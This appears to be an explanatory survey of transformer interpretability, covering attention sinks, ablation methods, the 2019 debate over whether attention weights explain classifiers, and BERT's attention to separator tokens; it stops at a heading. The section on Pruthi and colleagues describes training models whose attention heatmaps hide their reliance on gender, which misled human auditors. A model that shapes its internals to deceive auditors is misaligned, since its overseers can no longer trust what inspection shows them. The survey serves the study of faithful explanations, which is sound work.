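# Salient Attention Patterns and Activations That Carry No Functional Weight

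## Attention weights, contributions and removal tests

A transformer is a type of neural network used for nearly all current language models and many models that work on images. An input enters as lists of numbers, which a stack of layers alters step by step until the last layer gives the output. Researchers who want to know how an output came about often start with what stands out in these numbers, such as a word that draws most of the attention, an entry far larger than its neighbours, or a unit that responds strongly to one concept. The output may not depend on these patterns, even when they are easy to spot and seem to have a purpose. The usual check is a removal test, or ablation, in which researchers take the component out, run the model again on the same inputs and measure what changes. Sometimes almost nothing changes, and that result can have several quite different causes.

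### Tokens and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small patches in an image. Each token starts as a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers, and every layer reads the vectors, computes an update and adds it on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so a component can affect the model's output only through the vector it adds.

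Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which had eight heads per attention layer. It represented each token as a vector of 512 numbers, and each head worked with vectors of 64.

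### One attention head, step by step

For each token, the head multiplies the token's residual stream by three learned matrices to produce three short vectors, called the query, key and value. The head uses queries and keys to match tokens with one another. The value holds the content that the head will copy.

To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in view, and divides each result by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. These are the scores. A function called softmax then turns scores into attention weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. Last, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them all up. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation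 is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push softmax into a range where training gradients almost vanish.

A language model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens to do so. The head therefore sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero and the remaining weights sum to one. An experimenter can mask any other token in the same way.

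The head's output then passes through an output projection, another learned matrix, before it reaches the residual stream. Descriptions of the transformer usually join the outputs of all heads end to end and multiply the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding the results, so each head makes a separate contribution that an experimenter can remove on its own. The queries and keys determine where a head reads from, and the values and output projection determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable.

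An attention map shows the weights a head assigns to tokens but not the vectors those weights multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) accounts for both by writing the head's output as a sum of terms α·f(x), where α is a token's attention weight and f(x) is its value vector after the output projection. The length of α·f(x) measures how much the token contributes, so a token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its f(x) is near zero. In BERT, an early language model, the length of f(x) typically differed from the head's average by about 22%, which would make weights a tolerable guide for ordinary tokens. But in the most uneven head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

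### A head with three tokens

Suppose a head has three tokens in view, with scores of 3.11, 0.41 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives about 22.5, 1.5 and 1, which total 25, so the attention weights are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Let the value vectors be (0.02, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and leave out the output projection to keep the arithmetic short. The head's output is

0.90 × (0.02, 0) + 0.06 × (3, 0) + 0.04 × (0, 4) = (0.198, 0.16)

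or about (0.20, 0.16). The first token takes 90% of the attention and supplies 0.018 of the first coordinate. Nearly everything else comes from two tokens that share a tenth of the attention between them.

There are at least three ways to test whether the first token matters here, and they disagree.

| Intervention | Weights | Head output | Distance from the original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | (0.198, 0.16) | 0 |
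| Set the first token's value vector to zero | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | (0.18, 0.16) | 0.02 |
| Set the whole head's output to zero | no effect on output | (0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Hide the first token and renormalise | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | (1.8, 1.6) | 2.15 |

Zeroing the first token's value vector barely changes the head's output. Zeroing the whole head removes a small vector. When the first token is hidden, all of the attention goes to the other two tokens, and the output vector becomes more than nine times as long. The first token therefore keeps the head's output small by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to the other two.

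Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this factor in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*. When one token has a value vector near zero and an attention weight a, the head's output is approximately (1 − a) times what it would have been without that token. Here a is 0.90, so the output is about a tenth of (1.8, 1.6), or (0.18, 0.16). The weight on the first token therefore gates the head's output. If that weight were 0.50 and the other tokens split the rest in the same proportions, the head would output about (0.91, 0.80) from the same value vectors.

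An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many other tokens, whatever its meaning. The term describes the attention pattern, not what the token does. When the sink's value is near zero and its weight is near 1, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, which is called a no-op. Under softmax, a head cannot attend to nothing, but attending to such a sink is one way to get the same effect.

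In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built a trained equivalent of the three-token example by teaching a one-head network a task on sequences of 32 random vectors. The head had to leave the residual stream unchanged for some tokens and write a substantial update for the others. The first token had no task of its own. After training, tokens that needed no update placed 99.3% of their attention on the first token, while those that needed one placed 1.2% there. The first token's projected value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

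Setting the sink token's value to zero left the network's mean squared error unchanged at 0.0187, while hiding the token and renormalising raised it to 0.144. When Fesser and colleagues kept the attention weights but replaced the sink's value with an ordinary token's, the error rose to 0.500. The heavy weight on the sink could therefore have a large effect on the output, but the sink's own value contributed nothing. Because the task called for no-ops and the design supplied a token for them, the experiment shows that training can produce this arrangement, but not how often it occurs in large models.

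When a head attends almost entirely to the sink but outputs almost nothing, the sink's value vector must be small. Suppose the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. The other tokens can cancel at most εV of the sink's contribution, so the sink's value vector can be no longer than (δ + εV) / (1 − ε), which approaches zero as ε and δ do.

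Fu and colleagues tried the value test on full-size language models. In Qwen3-8B, they zeroed the first token's value vector only in heads where that token received more than 75% of the attention on average. The mean score over nine benchmarks was 70.38, compared with 70.36 for the unmodified model. When they zeroed the vector in every head, the mean fell to 64.10, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 75.42 to 50.27. They call this loss negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the 25-point drop on MMLU, although the larger Qwen3-14B lost only about one point on average. The first token's content probably isn't needed in the heads where it receives most of the attention, but is useful in some of the others.

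### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To remove a component, an experimenter has to put something in its place. For example, a head might write (1, 0) on half of all inputs and (3, 0) on the other half. Zero ablation replaces its output with (0, 0). Mean ablation replaces it with the average over a set of inputs, here (2, 0). Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input drawn at random, which is either (1, 0) or (3, 0).

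*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) groups zero, mean and resample ablation together because the replacement never depends on the current input, so each method removes all the information the component carried about that input. The methods differ in what else they remove, which is easier to see if a head's output is split into its average and the current input's deviation from that average, as in the appendix to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025). Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation replaces the deviation with one from another input.

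Zero ablation is the harshest of the three in most settings. Later layers learned to work with the component's usual output in the residual stream, and replacing it with zero can put them in a state that never occurred in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut models down to the parts that one task needs, and had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. Mean ablation also has a weakness, since its result depends on which inputs are averaged. In preliminary runs for *Thinking Sparks!*, it lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50 both for heads linked to reasoning and for a comparison group, so it hardly distinguished the two groups.

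Li and Janson separate two sources of damage from ablation. One is deletion, the loss of information the model was using, and the other is spoofing, the harm done when the replacement feeds later layers something misleading or inconsistent. To limit spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts performance least, a method they call optimal ablation. On a task about names in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. Much of the damage measured by these other methods can therefore be spoofing. On this account, a large effect needs more careful interpretation than a small one, though small effects can be hard to interpret too.

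The result of a removal test also depends on where the head is zeroed. The correct place is the head's slice of the input to the output projection. The layer's output can be divided into the same number of slices, so code that zeroes one of those runs without an error, but the projection has already mixed all the heads together. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared the two versions on GPT-2 small. The measured effects of the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated between the two versions (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

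### Four meanings of "does no work"

Saying that a component "does no work", the natural conclusion when ablating it changes little, can describe four different situations. A single ablation on a single task is not enough to distinguish them all.

The simplest case is that the component writes almost nothing. Raising the first token's score in the three-token example until the weights are 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001 makes the head write about (0.02, 0.004). Zero ablation reveals this case because the head's output is already close to zero. Mean ablation can mislead. If the head is active on other inputs, its average output is a sizeable vector, and substituting it may do damage unrelated to the head's role on this input.

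An attention head is inactive on a given input if setting its output to zero barely changes the result. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of identifying such heads in 14 language models, using attention weights, value vectors or head outputs. The average length of a head's output, relative to the other heads in its layer, ranked first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. The method compares heads within a layer because raw lengths vary so much with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a value-vector length of 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

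A component may instead write the same vector for every input. For example, a head might add (2, 1) to the residual stream on every text. Its mean output and its output on any other text are then also (2, 1), so mean and resample ablation change nothing. The head carries no information about the input, but if later layers rely on the vector, the model may fail badly when zero ablation removes it. The sign of this case is that zero ablation damages the model and the other two ablations do not.

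Fesser and colleagues found something similar in pretrained image models. Some attention sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and wrote nearly the same update to every token. Zeroing the sink's value substantially changed the model's final representations, but replacing it with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from a different image, had a much smaller effect. They had proposed that these sinks broadcast global information about the image, but they concede that in the heads they tested, what the sinks broadcast was largely the same across images.

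Redundancy is harder to detect. Suppose heads A and B each add 1 to the same coordinate, and a later layer responds whenever that coordinate exceeds 0.5. Removing either head leaves the coordinate at 1, so each looks idle under zero ablation, even though the layer needs at least one of them to respond. Mean and resample ablation of one head at a time also miss the redundancy, because the other head still supplies the signal. Only a joint ablation, which removes both heads at once, reveals it.

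Backup components may also have little effect until something else fails. Researchers call this self-repair. Later components make up for an ablated one, so the measured effect is smaller than the ablated component's normal contribution. In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small is given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and favours "Mary". Three heads known as name movers do much of the copying of the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one at 2.57, in the units of its raw output scores. Removing all three name movers changed it by only 0.28. Eight other heads compensate when the three are gone, and removing those together with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

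Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a truly irrelevant component can look identical in every measurement that considers one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows when the name movers are gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation.

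The last possibility is that the component writes something the measured task does not use. Imagine a head that writes (0, 5) whenever a text contains a sum, and a test on capital cities that depends only on the first coordinate. Zero, mean and resample ablation all leave the test score unchanged, and so does removing the head together with any number of similar ones. Detecting the head's effect requires a different task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clear example in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing five heads chosen for their effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut performance on GSM8K by about 41% and on plain arithmetic by about 60%, but lowered a general score by only about 1%. Anyone who checked only the general score would have concluded that the five heads were idle. Mean ablation gave similar drops (36%, 55% and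 1%), so a missing constant vector cannot account for most of the damage.

The choice of metric can hide an effect even on the right task. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's 200 addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. But when Huang removed the five heads that mattered most on a separate copying task, one at a time, the log probability the model gave to the right answers fell by about 0.27 on average.

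## Attention weights as explanations of text classifiers

In 2019 researchers began to argue over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Most of the models they tested were small recurrent networks, usually BiLSTMs, not transformers. A BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted vectors. A final layer turns the sum into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Because each word had only one weight, it was easy to shade the words by weight and present the heatmap as the reason for the prediction.

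The heatmap shades each word according to the attention weight on its hidden state. The BiLSTM processes the whole text before the attention layer runs, so a word's hidden state can carry information from any other word.

### Other weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if an attention heatmap is faithful, meaning that it shows what produced the output, its weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and moving the weights to other words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTMs on seven two-way classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The texts ranged from tweets and film reviews to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words.

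"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The first is the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the word's input changes, here with the attention weights held fixed. The second is leave-one-out, which is the change in the output when the word is deleted. The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. In a simpler model that had no recurrent layer and processed each word separately before attention, agreement with gradients was much better, from 0.48 to 0.84. The recurrent layer is therefore a likely cause of the weaker agreement.

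For the other test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times per text. This often changed the output very little. For one negative film review, the model's predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01, and the word "waste" was highlighted in the heatmap. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

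Jain and Wallace also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while barely changing the prediction. They allowed the output to move by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. For the same review, they found weights that emphasized "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. They measured the difference between sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69, and many of the alternatives they found were close to the maximum. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes in discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, probably because a few words in the text reveal the diagnosis.

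Shuffling attention weights can leave the output almost unchanged when the hidden states are similar, as they often are in ordinary LSTMs. If every hidden state were the same vector h, any weights that sum to 1 would give a weighted average of h. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) tested this explanation by training LSTMs to keep their hidden states more diverse. Shuffling the weights then changed the output significantly, while an ordinary LSTM's output changed little on several of the same datasets.

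### Removing the top-weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. This is an easier test than whether the weights identify the important words in the original text. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

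In one design, the last attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the classifier's decision for only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing that sentence usually had a larger effect than removing one picked at random, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the two sentences' weights differed by 0.4.

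A small effect here may reflect redundancy. If several sentences in a question mention sport, any one of them is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared rankings by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of the two, as well as a random ranking.

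The attention ranking usually did better than a random order but often did much worse than the gradient ranking. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional layer before the attention, texts where the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner outnumbered texts where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Redundancy in the texts cannot explain that gap, because both rankings were tested on the same texts, but it may explain why the changes came so late. In several recurrent models that attended directly to words, the median text kept its original class until nearly every item was removed.

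The result depended heavily on how much the earlier layers mixed the words. When a convolution combined each word with at most two neighbours on either side, decisions changed much sooner than with a recurrent layer. They changed sooner still in models with no mixing, where attention did about as well as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

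### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations with gradients and leave-one-out but disputed Jain and Wallace's inference from the alternative weights. The attention layer and the rest of the network learn together, so weights inserted by hand are not weights that any trained model produced. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. A review of 179 words has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so the search's success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that a heatmap can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

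Wiegreffe and Pinter used six of the two-way classification tasks and first tested the premise that these tasks are a fair test of attention. They retrained the BiLSTM with uniform attention weights, so that every hidden state counted equally. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall, fell by 0.004 and 0.008 on two news datasets, and by 0.009 on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. The drops were larger for the IMDb film reviews (0.023), anemia (0.039) and diabetes (0.069). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it does not help anyone who wants to use a heatmap on such a task. A heatmap of a news article would still shade some words darker than others, although the classifier does almost as well with uniform weights.

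Jain and Wallace had also assumed that a large distance between two sets of weights is remarkable. To find out how much weights vary anyway, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST the weights hardly changed from one model to the next, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the distant alternatives looked much less remarkable. The objection therefore holds only for some data. Where it holds, heatmaps have a different problem, because retraining the same model produces different ones.

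The most important test addressed the premise that weights inserted by hand, one text at a time, can stand in for a real model's attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the first model's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. Its loss for each text was

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. They found such adversaries on all four remaining datasets. The average divergence was between 0.41 and 0.51, out of a possible 0.69, and the F1 scores matched those of the original models. The central finding of Jain and Wallace therefore survives in a weaker form. Real models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, though the search over single texts had exaggerated how different it can be at no cost.

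Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested the remaining premise, that the alternative weights are equally good explanations. They imposed a fixed set of attention weights, during both training and testing, on a simple network that processes each word separately from its neighbours. Weights that single out useful words should help such a network. Its F1 scores were as follows.

| Dataset | Uniform weights | Weights it learned itself | Original BiLSTM's weights | Adversary's weights |
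|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights were the best or nearly the best guide on every dataset, and the adversary's weights were a poor guide on three of the four. This is good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on words that are useful for the task. It is weaker evidence about why the BiLSTM made a given prediction, because weights can be useful to another network even if the BiLSTM did not depend on them. The diabetes comparison is also uneven because the adversary used a stronger λ and its F1 score had fallen to 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original.

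Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion is closer to Jain and Wallace's than their title suggests. They agreed that adversarial attention distributions should concern anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful explanation of a prediction. The correlation result they had conceded was later challenged on other grounds. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes work by Neely and colleagues, who found that a range of importance measures agree little with one another. If so, a low correlation between attention and one of these measures does not show which is wrong. Jain and Wallace's results partly address this objection, because on nearly every dataset gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

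### Training a model to hide what it uses

All these experiments leave it uncertain which words a model needs. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks where they knew which words the model needed. In one, a model sorted short biographies into physicians and surgeons. The data contained few female surgeons and few male physicians, so words such as "she" and "Mr." helped the model tell them apart. In another, the label was the gender of the pronouns in a biography. In a third, they attached an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia to a film review, and the model had to classify whether the review was positive.

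They then trained models to keep attention off the words that mattered by adding a penalty of −λ log(1 − A) to the training loss, where A is the total attention on those words. The penalty is zero when A is zero and grows without limit as A approaches 1. The table compares training with and without the penalty. "Attention" is the share that fell on the penalised words.

| Task and model | Accuracy with the words removed | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
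|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4%, attention 50.3% | 96.7%, attention below 0.01% |
| Gender from pronouns, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100%, attention 96.8% | 100%, attention below 0.000001% |
| Film review, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9%, attention 77.7% | 61.0%, attention 0.07% |
| Film review, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8%, attention 96.2% | 90.2%, attention below 0.001% |

The BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy on the film reviews, but BERT, a transformer, lost almost none. For BERT, Pruthi and colleagues penalised the attention head that gave the words the most weight, so that an auditor who checked each head would not find one that gave those words much weight. They applied the penalty only to attention from the token whose final vector BERT uses for classification.

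Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways a model can use pronouns while giving them tiny attention weights. A BiLSTM can move the pronouns' information into neighbouring hidden states before attention is applied. When the weights on the pronouns were set to exactly zero after training, the BiLSTM still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly. A model without a recurrent layer cannot move information this way. It instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their tiny weights, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. Kobayashi and colleagues measure a word's contribution by multiplying its weight by its vector length. This could reveal the long vectors, but not information that has moved to other words.

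Pruthi and colleagues also showed heatmaps from the biography models to three graduate students, who judged 50 predictions for each kind of heatmap. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention and 0% when they saw manipulated attention, although the manipulated model relied just as much on gender. They still gave the manipulated heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Heatmaps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's also hid the influence of gender completely but scored only 1.00, because they tended to put all the weight on one uninformative word.

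The conclusion hardly depends on the three students, who are a small sample. The models themselves computed the weights in these heatmaps, so the objection to weights inserted by hand does not apply. The experiment means that an auditor who relies on attention has to know, or trust, how the developer trained the model, though it does not show that ordinary training hides anything.

### What an explanation is for

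The disagreement was partly about what "explanation" means. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithful explanations, which accurately represent how the model reached its decision, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. An explanation can be one without being the other. The manipulated heatmaps of Pruthi and colleagues were plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this perhaps the worst combination in cases such as a judge relying on a model's prediction that someone will reoffend.

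They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting explanations, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

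Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumptions behind both sides' experiments. Jain and Wallace looked for different explanations of the same decision on a single text, which assumes that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary depends on a stronger assumption, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If that is false, two models that make the same predictions can have different heatmaps that are both faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg do not defend these assumptions. They think that no explanation simpler than the model can be faithful on every input, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They call instead for measures of how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or inputs.

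Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention for this purpose at all. Most of the papers in the dispute want to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction, and saliency methods exist to do exactly that. One such method multiplies the gradient for a word by the word's input vector:

saliency of word i = ∇f(xᵢ) · xᵢ

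Here xᵢ is the word's vector and ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to it. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the vector. Multiplying by xᵢ estimates what the word contributed, which may be little even where the output is very sensitive. Other saliency methods average gradients along a path from a blank input, pass relevance backwards through the network layer by layer, or delete words and run the model again.

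The main advantage of saliency methods is that they cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one intermediate step, where the vectors have already mixed. They also take little compute, since a gradient needs only one backward pass. But Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable, that deleting words can produce inputs unlike any in training, and that scores for separate words cannot describe how the words interact. They still consider the role of attention inside a model worth studying. Their case is strong for their stated goal, and it suggests that much of the dispute is about a tool poorly suited to that goal.

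Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked 180 people with no background in computer vision or language processing to predict when an image classifier would be right or wrong. Of the nine groups in the study, five saw heatmaps, three saw other kinds of explanation and one saw none. The heatmaps did not significantly improve people's trust or their ability to predict the classifier's behaviour. Some of the other explanations did, including those that described what would have to change in the image for the classifier to decide differently. The heatmaps came from saliency methods applied to a convolutional network, so the study did not test attention weights, despite its title. Its results count against using heatmaps to help lay users, but they have no bearing on whether attention is faithful.

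How much attention weights explain also depends on the task. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature that followed the 2019 papers, including work by Vashishth and colleagues on several kinds of task. When the input is a single text, as in sentiment classification, attention acts much like a gate on each word, and its weights explain little. Tasks with two sequences, such as translation, are different. Bastings and Filippova note that uniform weights substantially damage a translation model, while random weights barely affect text classification. The original dispute was therefore mostly about tasks in which attention had little effect. Bibal and colleagues also note that few of these studies examined models with more than one attention head, such as transformers.

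### Attention patterns in a bracket task

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a theoretical result about small transformers and Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types. The string ({}) is valid, for example, but ({)} is not. Predicting which closing bracket may come next requires the type of the last unmatched open bracket. A programmer would keep the open brackets on a stack and remove each one when its partner arrives. The natural attention pattern would put the weight on the bracket at the top of the stack, and earlier researchers had reported heads that did this.

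Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer does not need this pattern. They considered two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, such a model can predict optimally at every length only if each matched pair cancels out in the second layer. Leaving aside normalisation, with s for a bracket's attention score and v for its value vector, the condition is

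e^(s_open) v_open + e^(s_close) v_close = 0

Many combinations of scores and values satisfy this condition, including one with the same score for every token. With equal scores, a closing bracket only needs a value vector opposite to its partner's. Matched pairs then cancel in the sum, and the feed-forward part of the layer can compute the answer from the unmatched brackets. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with uniform attention can generate the language at any length, and the uniform models they trained reached more than 99% accuracy. These models' attention maps are the same for every string of a given length, so they contain no information about the brackets.

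Ordinary training did not favour the stack pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all the models predicted the last closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy. On one test string, the average sum of squared differences between different models' attention maps was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random maps. When they fixed the first layer to the minimal form that the theory assumes, the average fell to 0.24, so the architecture can greatly restrict the variation.

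These models had not fully learned the rule. They trained on strings shorter than 28 brackets and did much worse on strings of 400 to 500. Models in which matched pairs came closer to cancelling did better on the long strings, and a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved performance further. An attention map cannot show the relation between scores and values that predicted this success. Models with different maps may also use different algorithms, in which case each map could be accurate about its own model. That would contradict the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, but it would not make attention irrelevant in either model.

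### Attention in large language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 places more emphasis on whether an explanation predicts the effect of an intervention. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies much the same logic as Serrano and Smith to the prompts of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It replaces whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence markers, starting with the sentences that an attribution method ranks highest, and measures how quickly the probability of the original answer falls. The faster the fall, the more faithful the attribution is taken to be. But a prompt full of these markers is unlike normal text, so some of the fall may be due to spoofing, in Li and Janson's sense, rather than the loss of needed information.

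*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this concern into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful, for a given model and set of interventions, if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance and the model was trained to handle the altered states that the interventions create. By this standard, shuffling the weights in 2019 was a poor test, because the BiLSTMs had never been trained with weights detached from their hidden states. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar complaint. Serrano and Smith's rescaling was a partial remedy, because it kept the attention layer's output from shrinking in a way that never happens in training.

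Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, study attention in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. They started from the idea that function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation) help a model carry context across a sentence. Some of their results support this idea. Adding commas at clause boundaries improved predictions 40 to 80 tokens later. If the benefit came from attention to function words, increasing that attention should also help. They added a constant to the attention score of every function word, in all heads and layers, which raised the attention on these words by 16% to 24%. This made no difference in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, had mixed effects in OPT that roughly cancelled out, and appeared to harm the larger Llama model.

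They conclude that function words contribute through what their vectors contain rather than how much attention they receive. The evidence for this is thin. They ran the Llama tests with only two random seeds, and they confirmed the increase in attention only for words five tokens back, but the predictions they measured depended on words 40 to 90 tokens back. Training may also have brought the weights close to the best values it can reach, in which case extra attention would not help even if the existing weights mattered a great deal. The experiment is better evidence against methods that save memory by discarding the stored keys and values of tokens that have received little attention, on the assumption that those tokens matter least.

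## BERT's attention to separator tokens

Researchers first studied heavily attended tokens in detail in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole passage at once, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides. Google trained it to fill in hidden words and to judge whether the second half of a passage really followed the first.

BERT's input includes two kinds of special token that don't represent words. The classification token, CLS, comes first in every input, and classifiers use its final vector to make predictions about the whole passage. The separator token, SEP, comes at the end of every input and also marks the boundary between two texts. An input made of two paragraphs therefore has one CLS and two SEPs.

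### Attention in the middle layers

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Most passages were 128 tokens long, so the two separator tokens in each would together receive about 1/64 of the attention if heads spread it evenly. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half. Heads in the earliest layers often attended to CLS instead, and heads in the last layers often attended to full stops and commas.

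Clark and colleagues speculated that heads attend to the separator token, SEP, as a no-op when their function does not apply. For example, in one head in layer 8, the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, and words that are not nouns mostly attend to SEP. The head picks out the right verb for 87% of direct objects. The separator is always available as a no-op, since it appears in every input and training never masks it. If the separator instead gathered a summary of its paragraph for other heads to read, it should attend broadly over the paragraph, but separators placed more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other.

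### The gradient test

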